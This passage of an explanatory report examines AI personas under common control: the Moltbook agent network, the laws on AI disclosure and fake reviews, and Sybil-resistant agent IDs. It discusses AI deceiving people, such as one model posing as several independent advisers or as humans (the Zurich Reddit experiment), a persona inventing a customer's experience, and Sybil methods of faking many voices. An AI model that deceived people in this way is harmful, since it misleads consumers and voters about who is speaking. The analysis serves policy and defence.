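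But a request shows only what the person making it knows. If the kettle shop asks for three advisers who seem independent, the model isn't deceiving the shop, which knows that one model plays all three. The shop can't agree on behalf of the shopper, who hasn't consented to being advised this way.

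## Moltbook and the question of how many people stand behind the agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network, in late January 2026. Every account that posted there was supposed to be an AI agent, whereas the fake reviewers in the AISI test passed for people. Humans were only "welcome to observe".

The site looked like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks from its owner's computer. According to a screenshot on Willison's blog, an owner sent the agent a link to Moltbook's instructions, the agent signed up and sent back a claim link, and the owner posted on X to prove ownership.

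*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and worked through it, reading the latest posts and sometimes writing one. The owner also kept files that set the agent's personality. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that these files determine what an agent believes, how it talks and which topics it takes up, and calls the result a "programmable persona".

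Observers had several reasons to see many separate minds. Each agent had its own name and profile, and apparently its own owner and job. The German broadcaster DW describes assistants sharing affectionate complaints about the people they worked for. Other agents founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism or wrote manifestos against humanity. It would have been remarkable if thousands of agents with different owners had arrived at such ideas separately. Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity", according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also impressed at first, but later called the site a "dumpster fire". Some researchers took the site's description at face value. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that "there are no human users in the interaction loop".

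Most threads were much duller than the famous ones. Of the 1.3 million posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected from the first 40 days, 60% received no comments, and 91% of authors whose posts received comments never replied in their own threads.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that Moltbook's two founders were joining Meta's superintelligence lab.

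### Two counts of owners

At the end of January, the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the X accounts linked to agents' profiles and seem to have found the opposite.

| | Wiz | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
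|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 January to 1 February | 27 January to 9 March |
| Agents | 1.5 million registered | 108,490 with collected profiles |
| Owners | About 17,000 in the database | 106,916 linked X handles |
| Agents per owner | 88 on average | Exactly one for 99.99% of handles |

Both counts can be right, because they cover different populations. Registering an agent took one automated request, and Moltbook did not limit how many agents a person could register. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had his own agent register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million includes those accounts, the remaining ones average about 29 per owner.

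Even 29 may be misleading, because many of the agents may have had no recorded owner. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. Wiz says the agents were "associated with" the 17,000 owners, but it published only the two totals and their ratio, not how many agents each owner had. The totals could be the same if every owner had one agent and the other 1.48 million were unclaimed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* treats the ratio as a sign of "heavy centralization", which is possible but can't be confirmed without that breakdown.

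Zerhoudi and colleagues worked mainly from agents that had been active, and most registered agents were never active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents, while Moltbook's homepage once showed more than 2.8 million registered ones. The Zerhoudi study also covers five more weeks than Wiz's review, which helps explain why it includes more owners.

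### A handle is not a person

One person can open many X accounts. The study would count someone who claimed fifty agents from fifty different handles as fifty owners with one agent each. Only eight of the 106,916 handles had more than one agent, which is surprisingly few for a site that attracted people who enjoy running agents. The claiming process may have steered owners towards a separate handle for each agent, in which case the 99.99% figure reflects that process more than how many agents each person ran.

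The handles themselves reveal little. The study calls 71.1% of them "ghosts", because they had a default profile picture and no description, and the median handle had no followers. Throwaway accounts look like this, but so do the accounts of people who joined X only to claim an agent. Since 98.8% of all handles had the default picture, "ghost" mostly means a blank description.

The 71.1% comes to about 76,000 ghost handles. If every handle on the site belonged to a different person, the site had 106,916 owners. If instead people ran the ghosts in batches of fifty, and the other handles still had one owner each, about 1,500 people controlled all the ghosts and the site had roughly 32,000 owners. The study's figures would be identical in both cases, so they do not support its conclusion that there were "no bot farms and no coordinated multi-agent operators".

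Wiz's data is good evidence that the number of registered agents was useless as a count of people. The handle data suggests that few people openly ran several agents under one handle. Someone reading a thread in which twenty agents agree would want to know whether they have twenty controllers or one, but neither dataset can show this.

Other researchers looked for common control in the agents' behaviour. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 agents and found at least one possible sign of coordination in 13.7% of them. The signs vary greatly in strength. One was an agent commenting on its own posts, which involves no other account. Another was identical text. The largest case was a command for creating a cryptocurrency token, which appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, but the command has a fixed format, so unrelated people could have copied it from the same instructions. An innocent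 explanation is harder to find for 141 accounts whose names all began with "coalition_node_". The 13.7% figure could be too high because some of the signs are weak, or too low because a careful operator would leave none.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. That is likely, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within a minute of the post. Unrelated programs watching for new posts would therefore often reply close together too. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than other agents' comments, which Li acknowledges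 could point to several operators. But varied wording doesn't rule out a single operator, either on Moltbook or in covert campaigns on ordinary platforms.

If Li is right about the four accounts, one person wrote almost a third of those comments, and an accurate count of owners would not have revealed it. A count of owners also doesn't show what their agents had in common, so even 106,916 separate owners would not have meant that many independent views. Every agent that followed Moltbook's checklist took instructions from the same source. Few agents named their model in their profiles, but 89% of those that did named Claude.

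### How much did people steer the posts?

Li also tried to separate agents that posted by themselves from agents that people prompted. A timer woke each agent, so an agent that acted only on its timer should have posted at fairly even intervals, while a person might prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, the score is 0.25. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

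Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. These figures exclude the 82% of accounts that posted less often. The human-influenced group is about 5,400 accounts, roughly a tenth of all accounts that posted.

There are good reasons to doubt that people were steering all 5,400 agents. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. If the calculation counts that break as a gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours throughout the fortnight would score just over 1 and be classed as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fortnight, Moltbook changed its checklist to make agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. An agent that followed the new instruction would have become irregular without human involvement.

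Irregular timing is common among accounts that nobody could be operating by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the gaps between actions by each of the 100 busiest agents that were still active, and found irregular timing in 99 of them. One agent had acted 58,995 times, with a typical gap of about a hundredth of a second. A person may well have written the program behind such an account, but did not prompt each post.

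Li's main evidence for the method comes from the site's return after a shutdown. Every agent needed new login details, so its owner had to step in. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that closely managed agents returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share was unusually high over the first three days, and attributes this to autonomous agents needing no manual reconfiguration and returning before human operators. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is much weaker support than Li suggests.

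The method can also miss human control. If an owner writes an opinion into an agent's personality file and lets the agent post on a timer, the agent will post the owner's view every four hours and be classified as autonomous.

Li also traced six viral themes, including consciousness and the lobster religion, to the first account that posted about each. None came from a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts, and four accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous one about half the time:

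0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51

The origin of the phrase "my human" is clearer. Moltbook's own instructions had suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The phrase appeared in 17.2% of the content before the shutdown, and readers could easily have taken it for a shared attitude that the agents had developed among themselves.

No study has produced a reliable figure for how much people steered the agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents over 61 days, gives no estimate and states that its data cannot distinguish autonomous agents from those that people directed or operated, because Moltbook did not check which were which. Li's figures are best read as evidence that many agents did not keep to a steady schedule.

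### People posing as AI

Some accounts may have had no AI behind them. Wiz found that a person could publish a post as an "agent" with a simple request, and that the site had no way to tell whether an AI had written it. For a time, outsiders could also edit existing posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told Huamani that the content was probably a mix of posts written by people, posts written by AI, and posts written by AI on topics a person had chosen.

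People posing as AI agents on Moltbook reversed the deception in the Zurich experiment, where AI posed as people. Every Moltbook post effectively carried an AI label, which was false if a person had typed the post. If an agent's owner had told it what to say, the label was true, but readers could still mistake the owner's idea for the agent's.

The mistake mattered because people read the posts as evidence of what AI agents do when left alone. A manifesto against humanity that someone typed as a joke isn't evidence of that. Some people may also have lost money. Li reports that a joke cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines had become sentient.

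Not everyone who posed as an agent meant to deceive. Some may have been playing a game, and Li accepts that timing cannot distinguish manipulation from testing or performance. But screenshots of the posts reached people who did not know that anyone was pretending.

On 25 February, Moltbook introduced a maths puzzle that agents had to solve before a new post became visible. At best, this shows that the poster has access to a model. A person can have a chatbot solve the puzzle and then post their own text. Moltbook could not easily verify more than this, because OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and the site receives only the finished post, which doesn't show whether the agent chose the topic, the owner suggested it, or the owner wrote every word.

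After Meta bought Moltbook, the site changed its terms to say that "users must take full responsibility for AI agents’ actions", as quoted by Digital Today. This is reasonable where the owner chose the agent's instructions and could have switched it off. But a ghost handle does little to help an injured person find the owner, and the owner may not have been behind the post. The open database had exposed the login keys of 1.5 million agents, and anyone who copied a key before Moltbook replaced it could have posted as that agent.

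## Laws on AI disclosure and on fake independent opinions

Moltbook's new terms made users responsible for their agents, but a website's terms bind only its users. Legislators have written broader rules. Some laws require AI systems to identify themselves as AI, and others, mostly consumer laws, forbid businesses to fake independent opinions. These laws cover parts of the problem, but as of December 2026 none of the main ones contains a general duty to disclose that several apparent personalities are under common control.

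### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed AI-disclosure law is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. It places duties on providers, who develop an AI system (or have one developed) and offer it under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system in their work. A shop that builds chat advisers on another company's model and runs them under its own name would probably be both. Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the company supplying the model may be a separate party with its own obligations.

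Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article as amended in July 2026. The first four paragraphs contain the main duties.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The AI is obvious; crime-fighting uses authorised by law |
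| 2 | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made | Help with standard editing; output that barely changes the input; authorised crime-fighting uses |
| 3 | Deployers of systems that read emotions or categorise people from biometric data | Tell the people exposed to the system | Crime-fighting uses permitted by law |
| 4 | Deployers who produce deepfakes, or publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the content is AI-made or AI-altered | A lighter duty for art and satire; text under human review and editorial responsibility; authorised crime-fighting uses |

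Paragraph 5 requires that people receive this information clearly, and no later than their first contact with the system or its output. Paragraph 6 leaves other disclosure laws in force, and paragraph 7 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage codes of practice.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed only certain obligations, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Only providers of generative systems already on the market got a grace period, which gave them until 2 December to start marking output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the code of practice is voluntary and covers marking and labelling, so it offers no approved way to meet the chatbot duty in paragraph 1. National authorities handle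 most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Paragraph 1 matters most for a system with several characters. It requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, so a provider with five characters complies by making clear that each one is AI.

### How the Commission interprets the duty

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but national authorities will presumably follow them.

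Under the guidelines, a provider can't rely on a line in its terms and conditions, on calling the program an "assistant", or on a general notice such as "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but companion chatbots and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat it. A system must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused.

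The exception for "obvious" AI is narrow, because an average person must have "almost no doubt left". Computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game can qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot that customers might take for a person does not. A human profile picture also makes the AI less obvious, so the kettle shop could hardly use this exception.

These rules are sensible for a single chatbot, but they could mislead customers who consult a panel. A notice for the whole website is too vague, so the shop would probably put an "AI" badge beside each adviser. Customers might then think that several AI systems had considered their question. This is a guess, which the shop could test by asking customers how many systems they thought had answered.

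One paragraph of the guidelines comes much closer to requiring disclosure of common control. It says that AI agents must disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission wants people to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. The paragraph also covers systems in which several agents work together. If every adviser announced that it was an AI acting for the shop, a customer could work out that they all had the same controller.

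How much this will achieve is uncertain. Article 50 itself mentions only the artificial nature of the system, so a court might decide that the Commission had added a duty legislators never passed. The Act also doesn't define "agent", as Nannini and colleagues note. The guidelines' examples are systems that make bookings, negotiate or buy things, and a persona that only answers questions may not count as an agent. A customer who knows that the shop is behind all the advisers still hasn't been told whether they judged the kettles separately and, like the readers in the Japan experiment, may not work that out.

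According to the guidelines, the duty is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust. Telling people about common control would serve all of these purposes. That is a good argument for amending Article 50 to require this disclosure, but the current text doesn't require it.

### Covert cases that Article 50 would miss

Some of the deception described in earlier sections could continue without breaking Article 50. AI-written text on public affairs needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission requires the reviewer to really examine the substance, not just correct the spelling. If an editor had properly checked a column by one of the seven invented writers in Bogus Bylines, the newspaper could have published it without an AI label, and readers would still not have known that one operation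 was submitting columns under seven names.

The Act also exempts people from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs twenty AI accounts as a hobby, all supporting the same politician, therefore has no duty as a deployer to label their posts. The company that built the system still has duties as a provider.

The Act does not cover AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Under the guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation need not tell participants which one they are talking to. An experiment like the one on Reddit might also be exempt. Research ethics would still apply, but the Zurich case showed how weak they can be when an ethics committee can only give advice.

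### American state laws on bots and companions

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about a message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all or nearly all made without a person. Operators who clearly disclose that the account is a bot are not liable under this law.

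A campaign could therefore run 500 accounts that all oppose the same ballot measure, as long as each one identified itself as a bot. The definition is also open to dispute when people and software work together. If an employee reads and approves every AI-written post, as the Zurich researchers did, the operator could claim that the posts are the result of a person.

Newer state laws differ mainly in when they require a notice. In Utah, a business must disclose that it is using AI when a customer clearly asks, and licensed professionals must disclose it at the start of some high-risk dealings. A 2025 Maine law requires a notice when a reasonable consumer might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person.

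New York and California also regulate companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with the user. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could be misled, and regular reminders for users the operator knows are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law does not cover bots that a business uses only for customer service.

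These reminders help people who might forget that they are talking to software. They would do less for the lonely user who asks three characters whether to leave her husband. She would get a reminder every three hours that none of them is human, but these laws don't require the operator to tell her that one program may have written all three answers.

### Sellers posing as independent reviewers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has a rule on reviews and testimonials, 16 CFR Part 465, that took full effect in October 2024. It forbids people and companies that sell products or services from inventing reviewers, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, or buying fake followers that misrepresent their influence. The rule covers fake reviews whether a person or a program writes them.

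Section 465.6, the most relevant to personas, prohibits a business from materially misrepresenting that a website, organisation or entity it controls provides independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gives the example of companies that sold trampolines and ran websites offering supposedly unbiased trampoline ratings. The FTC had brought a case against them under older law, and the rule now lets it seek civil penalties for the same conduct. The section excludes reviews by ordinary customers, which other sections cover, so a shop may still display its customers' reviews on its own website.

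The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains that "independent" refers only to claims that reviews don't come from a business offering the products under review. The provision on independence therefore requires honesty about the seller's control of reviews, but not about other kinds of control. Opinions can be independent of the seller without being independent of each other. If a hobbyist with no kettles to sell ran five personas that all praised one model, their opinions would be independent in the FTC's sense, even though a reader would have only one person's view.

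Two commenters asked the FTC for a safe harbour that would protect a business from liability if it disclosed its connection to the reviewer. The FTC refused. In the agency's view, a disclosure can't cure an express false claim that it contradicts. If a page's heading says "independent testers" and a footnote says "we own the testing company", the heading is still false. If the page only implies independence, whether it is deceptive depends on the overall impression it leaves, including the disclosure.

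The rule on insider reviews works more like disclosure of common control. If a manager asks staff to review the company's products, each review must clearly disclose the connection. A reader who finds ten reviews that all mention "my employer's product" can see why they agree. On a website, these disclosures must be unavoidable, so one that appears only when the customer clicks a link or hovers over an icon doesn't count, and nothing else on the page may contradict them. A duty to disclose common control could use the same strict standard, because five photographs and five job titles can easily give the impression of five independent people despite a line of small print.

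### Penalties and enforcement so far

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a court treated 1,000 fake reviews as 1,000 violations, the maximum would be about $53 million. The FTC can obtain these penalties only if it shows that the business knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances imply it knew.

The FTC began enforcing the rule with ten warning letters in December 2025. Its first settlement seems to have been with TruHeight, which sold supplements that were supposed to make children taller. The FTC alleged in April 2026 that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews for the company's website, and that bots posing as real people had posted comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The agreed judgment was $4 million, but the company and its owners will pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest, according to the FTC's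 announcement of the final order.

Of these cases, TruHeight's is the closest to one system speaking as many people. An AI label on each bot would have removed the claim that the commenters were human, but parents could still have mistaken the comments for evidence from several sources unless they also learned that TruHeight ran the bots.

In a second case, which concerns invented companies, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago business, in May 2026. According to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*, the complaint alleges more than 15,000 fictitious profiles on Google Search and Google Maps. The FTC says these profiles represented local repair firms that did not exist, and that callers reached representatives elsewhere, some in the Philippines. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews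 Rule* adds that the company allegedly had no technicians and tried to pass each job to someone else after the customer had paid.

Someone with a broken garage door might have called three of these firms to compare prices and reached the same company each time, thinking that the firms were competing for her business. The charges the FTC lists concern false locations, false appointments, fake reviews and obtaining financial information by deceit. None is specifically about the hidden connection between the firms, although that connection made her comparison worthless. The FTC also doesn't appear to have used section 465.6.

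The largest recent payment is the $100 million that the clothing retailer Shein agreed to in November 2026, without admitting liability. The allegations covered delivery times, the origin of cotton and customer reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*), so the sum is a poor guide to the penalty for faking opinions alone. The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews.

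A shop can create false agreement without inventing any reviewers if it hides negative reviews. Suppose 20 of 40 customers like a jacket and the shop hides the other 20 reviews. Visitors then see only recommendations, all from real and sincere customers. This practice was common before the rule. The FTC found that more than 4,500 shops using the review-management company Yotpo had automatically published only four- and five-star reviews. The rule now forbids shops from presenting such a selection as most or all of the reviews they received.

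### EU and UK consumer law

The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices lists practices that are always unlawful. Since May 2022, these have included submitting false consumer reviews or paying someone else to do so. The list also bans traders from posing as consumers, so a kettle manufacturer could not lawfully join a cookery forum as "a busy mum who loves this kettle", or use an AI persona to do so.

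The directive's general ban on misleading practices may be more useful against a panel of personas. A practice can mislead through its "overall presentation" even when every fact in it is correct. This fits the three advisers in the first section, who make only true statements about the kettle. The authorities must show that the presentation is likely to deceive an average consumer about one of several listed matters, such as the product's main features or the nature of the sales process. They must also show that it is likely to affect the consumer's decision. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 confirm that this law still applies to AI systems, so a trader can comply with the AI Act and still mislead its customers unlawfully.

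Britain has had similar bans since April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, without first going to court. It was already investigating Google and Amazon over fake reviews before these powers took effect. In 2025, both companies promised to do more to detect fake reviews and to penalise businesses that use them.

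### Fake comments on net neutrality

Consumer law protects buyers, so it doesn't cover most political speech. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments. In 2021, after an investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

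Both sides had produced fake comments. A campaign for repeal, funded by large broadband companies, spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. The campaign had hired marketing firms to find real supporters, for example by offering gift cards to people who signed up. Several of the firms instead took names and addresses from existing lists and submitted comments that the people had never seen. In support of net neutrality, a 19-year-old college student used software to send more than 7.7 million comments under invented names. Investigators could not discover who had sent another 1.6 million supporting comments under made-up identities.

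Three of the marketing firms paid a total of $4.4 million to settle in 2021, and three more paid $615,000 in 2023. The broadband companies paid no penalty. James's office found that they had ignored warning signs, but it had no evidence that they knew about the fraud and did not conclude that they had broken New York law.

This division of responsibility is hard to defend. The marketing firms told the lies and deserved to pay, but the campaign chose the message and commissioned millions of comments without making sure that real people endorsed them. A law that penalises only those who know about the fraud gives clients a reason not to ask questions. The FTC's rule partly avoids this because a business can break it by buying reviews that it should have known were fake. Civil penalties, however, require more than that.

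An AI-disclosure law would have changed little, because no one needs AI to paste a prepared text above a stranger's name. The deception lay in using strangers' names, not in using a prepared text, since real supporters often choose to send a campaign's standard letter. In principle, the number of copies shouldn't matter much, because the commission was supposed to weigh arguments, not count votes. But both sides clearly thought that numbers would impress someone, and politicians and journalists do cite them.

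### Five advisers in one shop

Suppose the kettle shop adds a parent and a retired repairman to the cook, the engineer and the bargain hunter, so it now has five advisers. One model writes all their replies. Each adviser has a clear "AI" badge, and the page presents their views as five separate opinions. They all recommend the same kettle, which the shop sells.

The badges satisfy Article 50(1), California's bot law and Maine's law, the main AI-disclosure laws, because customers know from the start that they are dealing with AI. In the EU, the badge may also have to make clear that the cook's face is artificial as well as his advice, because the Commission's definition of a deepfake includes a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist but plausibly could. If the advisers count as agents, under the guidelines they should also disclose that they act for the shop.

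The words around the advisers mainly determine whether the shop breaks the laws on fake opinions. In the United States, the heading "Five independent experts chose this kettle" probably violates section 465.6, because the shop controls the website, sells the kettle and claims the opinions are independent. The badges are no defence, because an opinion from an AI that the shop controls still comes from the shop. European and British authorities could probably treat the heading as misleading too.

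Without that heading, the case is much weaker. Customers on a shop's own website may well assume that the advisers work for the shop, so nothing suggests that the advisers are independent of the seller. Customers could still believe that five advisers had each compared the kettles and reached the same conclusion. Section 465.6 probably doesn't forbid giving them that impression, because the FTC defines "independent" so narrowly.

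The FTC could still use the general ban on deceptive practices that it enforced before the rule existed. It would have to show that the page was likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the mistake mattered to their choice. The sales test suggested earlier, which compares one adviser with several, could provide some of the evidence. The FTC would also need to establish that customers thought the opinions were separate, perhaps by asking them. No case of this kind against a panel of labelled AI personas seems to have been decided, so the result would be hard to predict.

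The parent persona might also write "I've used mine every morning for three years". This is false regardless of the badge. It might not count as a fake testimonial under Part 465, which applies when people are likely to believe that a real customer is speaking. But it could still mislead someone about how long the kettle lasts, which the general bans on deception would cover.

The gaps are larger when someone other than a seller runs the advisers. If a comparison website that sells no kettles ran the same panel, section 465.6 would not apply, and the authorities would have only the general bans. If a political group used five labelled personas to argue for a ballot measure, even those bans would usually not apply. The group could disclose that the personas were AI, as California requires, and still let voters believe that five systems had studied the measure and reached the same conclusion.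 None of the laws described above would require it to disclose that it had written all five sets of instructions.

### Free-speech objections

A legislature could close these gaps by requiring disclosure of common control. In the United States, such a requirement would face constitutional objections, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

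The objections are weakest for advertising. American courts generally let the government require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. A notice that the shop wrote all five recommendations seems to meet that test easily.

Trade associations still objected to similar duties when the FTC was writing its reviews rule, arguing that the section on insiders would punish speech that misled nobody. One gave the example of a review by the distant cousin of a retailer's low-paid employee. The FTC accepted much of this and limited the section to material relationships, those that would affect how much weight a reader gives the review. It also removed most of the duties concerning relatives. Another organisation feared that employees would have to reveal who they were. The FTC replied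 that a reviewer could remain anonymous and mention "my employer's product".

The same reply works for common control. A notice that "one company runs these five accounts" lets readers count the opinions correctly without naming anyone.

Political speech is harder to regulate. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because unpopular speakers may have good reasons to hide their names. An early version of California's bot law would have required platforms to act on reports of suspected bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people could use such reports to silence human opponents or force them to prove who they were. Legislators removed the requirement.

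A right to publish a leaflet anonymously doesn't obviously include a right to pose as five people who each wrote one. But a notice that links accounts can do harm even if it names no one. For example, someone who writes about politics under one pseudonym and about an abusive marriage under another may be safe only while nobody connects the two, and a law requiring people to link all their accounts would expose her.

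A narrower duty would apply only when one controller uses several voices to address the same audience on the same question and presents them as separate. It would not apply to her, or to a novelist whose readers know that one author invented all the characters. It would still cover the five advisers, the bots on TruHeight's pages and the political group with five personas.

Even this duty would be hard to enforce against individuals. To prove that one person runs five accounts, officials may have to identify the owner of each, and if the suspicion is wrong, they will have unmasked five innocent people. Businesses are a better place to start because they usually have to identify themselves to customers anyway, and they keep records of the instructions they give their software. An investigator can therefore establish who controls the advisers without exposing any private person.

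## Proposals to tie AI agents to an accountable owner

Officials can ask a registered business who writes the instructions for its AI advisers. On an open forum, they may not know whom to ask or how many parties are posting. Several groups have therefore proposed giving AI agents identities that can be traced to an owner, which means dealing with an old problem in computer science.

### Why one party can pose as many

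In a Sybil attack, someone gains influence over a system that counts identities by creating many false ones. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that such attacks are always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about people's resources and coordination.

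Suppose 20 members of a forum vote on the best kettle, and kettle A beats B by 12 votes to 8. If a man who sells kettle B opens ten extra accounts and votes for it with each one, B wins by 18 to 12. The forum's organisers want to prevent this without checking anyone's identity documents.

1. The organisers see only messages from a network, and one computer can send messages under any number of names. They need a test that one party can't pass many times.
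2. They could make each account solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for a minute. The slowest honest member must be able to pass, so a seller with ten times that member's computing power can solve ten puzzles in the same minute.
3. Even this limit holds only if every account takes the test at the same time. Otherwise one laptop can pass it for one account after another.
4. The organisers could instead admit any newcomer for whom three members vouch. But once the seller has three accounts, he can use them to vouch for a fourth, a fifth and so on.

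The organisers must therefore either assume that everyone has similar computing power and takes every test at the same time, or rely on someone who checks identities outside the network.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites set to screen out programs, used to provide some protection because a person had to solve them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that capable agents increasingly defeat them. Charging for accounts can still help, because an attack that Douceur's result shows is possible may not be worth the money. A $20 deposit per account would make the seller's ten votes cost $200. That might stop him, but the deposit would also keep out some honest members.

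Reputation scores have the same weakness as votes. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent registers identities A, B and C and uses them to report good dealings with its own identity D, so anyone checking D's record sees good reports from what appear to be three separate customers.

### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID combines a unique string with information such as past incidents, safety test results and the name of the deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. Whoever creates the ID can sign it digitally to prevent forgery. The ID must also be linked to what the instance writes, or an impostor could attach a trusted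 agent's ID to his own text.

Suppose the kettle seller now runs ten agents on the forum, all praising kettle B and each with a valid ID. A reader who opens the IDs learns that the accounts are AI and have the same deployer. But that deployer also runs agents for other customers, so the IDs don't show that one person controls all ten.

The IDs could reveal that the seller controls all ten agents if they identified the user, but Chan and colleagues think this may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, perhaps with only government authorities able to see the identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, published the following year, still lists as an open question when IDs should link to identifying information. IDs could also record which instance created which. That record would connect the ten agents if the seller started one that launched the other nine, but not if he started all ten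 himself. Chan and colleagues consider a case similar to the first, an influence campaign in which one instance creates many others to target individual people.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one service's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A global identifier would help a researcher follow one agent from forum to forum, but it would not show that several agents with different identifiers belong to the same owner.

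IDs also depend on cooperation, since someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can leave the ID off and pose as a person. Chan and colleagues would still let instances without IDs use services, perhaps with tighter limits on how much they can do.

### Credentials for distinct people

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a different approach, personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, gives a credential to an applicant after checking that they are a real person who doesn't already have one from that issuer. When the holder joins a forum, her phone sends a mathematical proof that she has a valid credential, without revealing which one. The proof produces a code that stays the same whenever she uses that forum but differs on every other site. The forum's operator can therefore tell if she opens a second account, without learning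 her name. Two sites can't match their records of her, even with the issuer's help.

If the forum required a credential for every account, the seller's ten agents would all have the same code. The forum's operator could refuse nine of them, or admit all ten and print "one of ten accounts held by the same person" beside each. Readers would learn that one person controlled the accounts only if the operator chose to tell them. An investigator could not get the seller's name from the code.

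These credentials distinguish one person from another, but one person can still control several accounts. The seller could pay nine strangers to lend him their credentials, and the ten accounts would look independent again, though he would need nine willing people instead of nine email addresses. If the forum accepted credentials from three issuers, he could also collect one from each. A credential also doesn't show that its holder wrote the posts, so a forum that wanted to label AI text would need another method.

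### China's split registry

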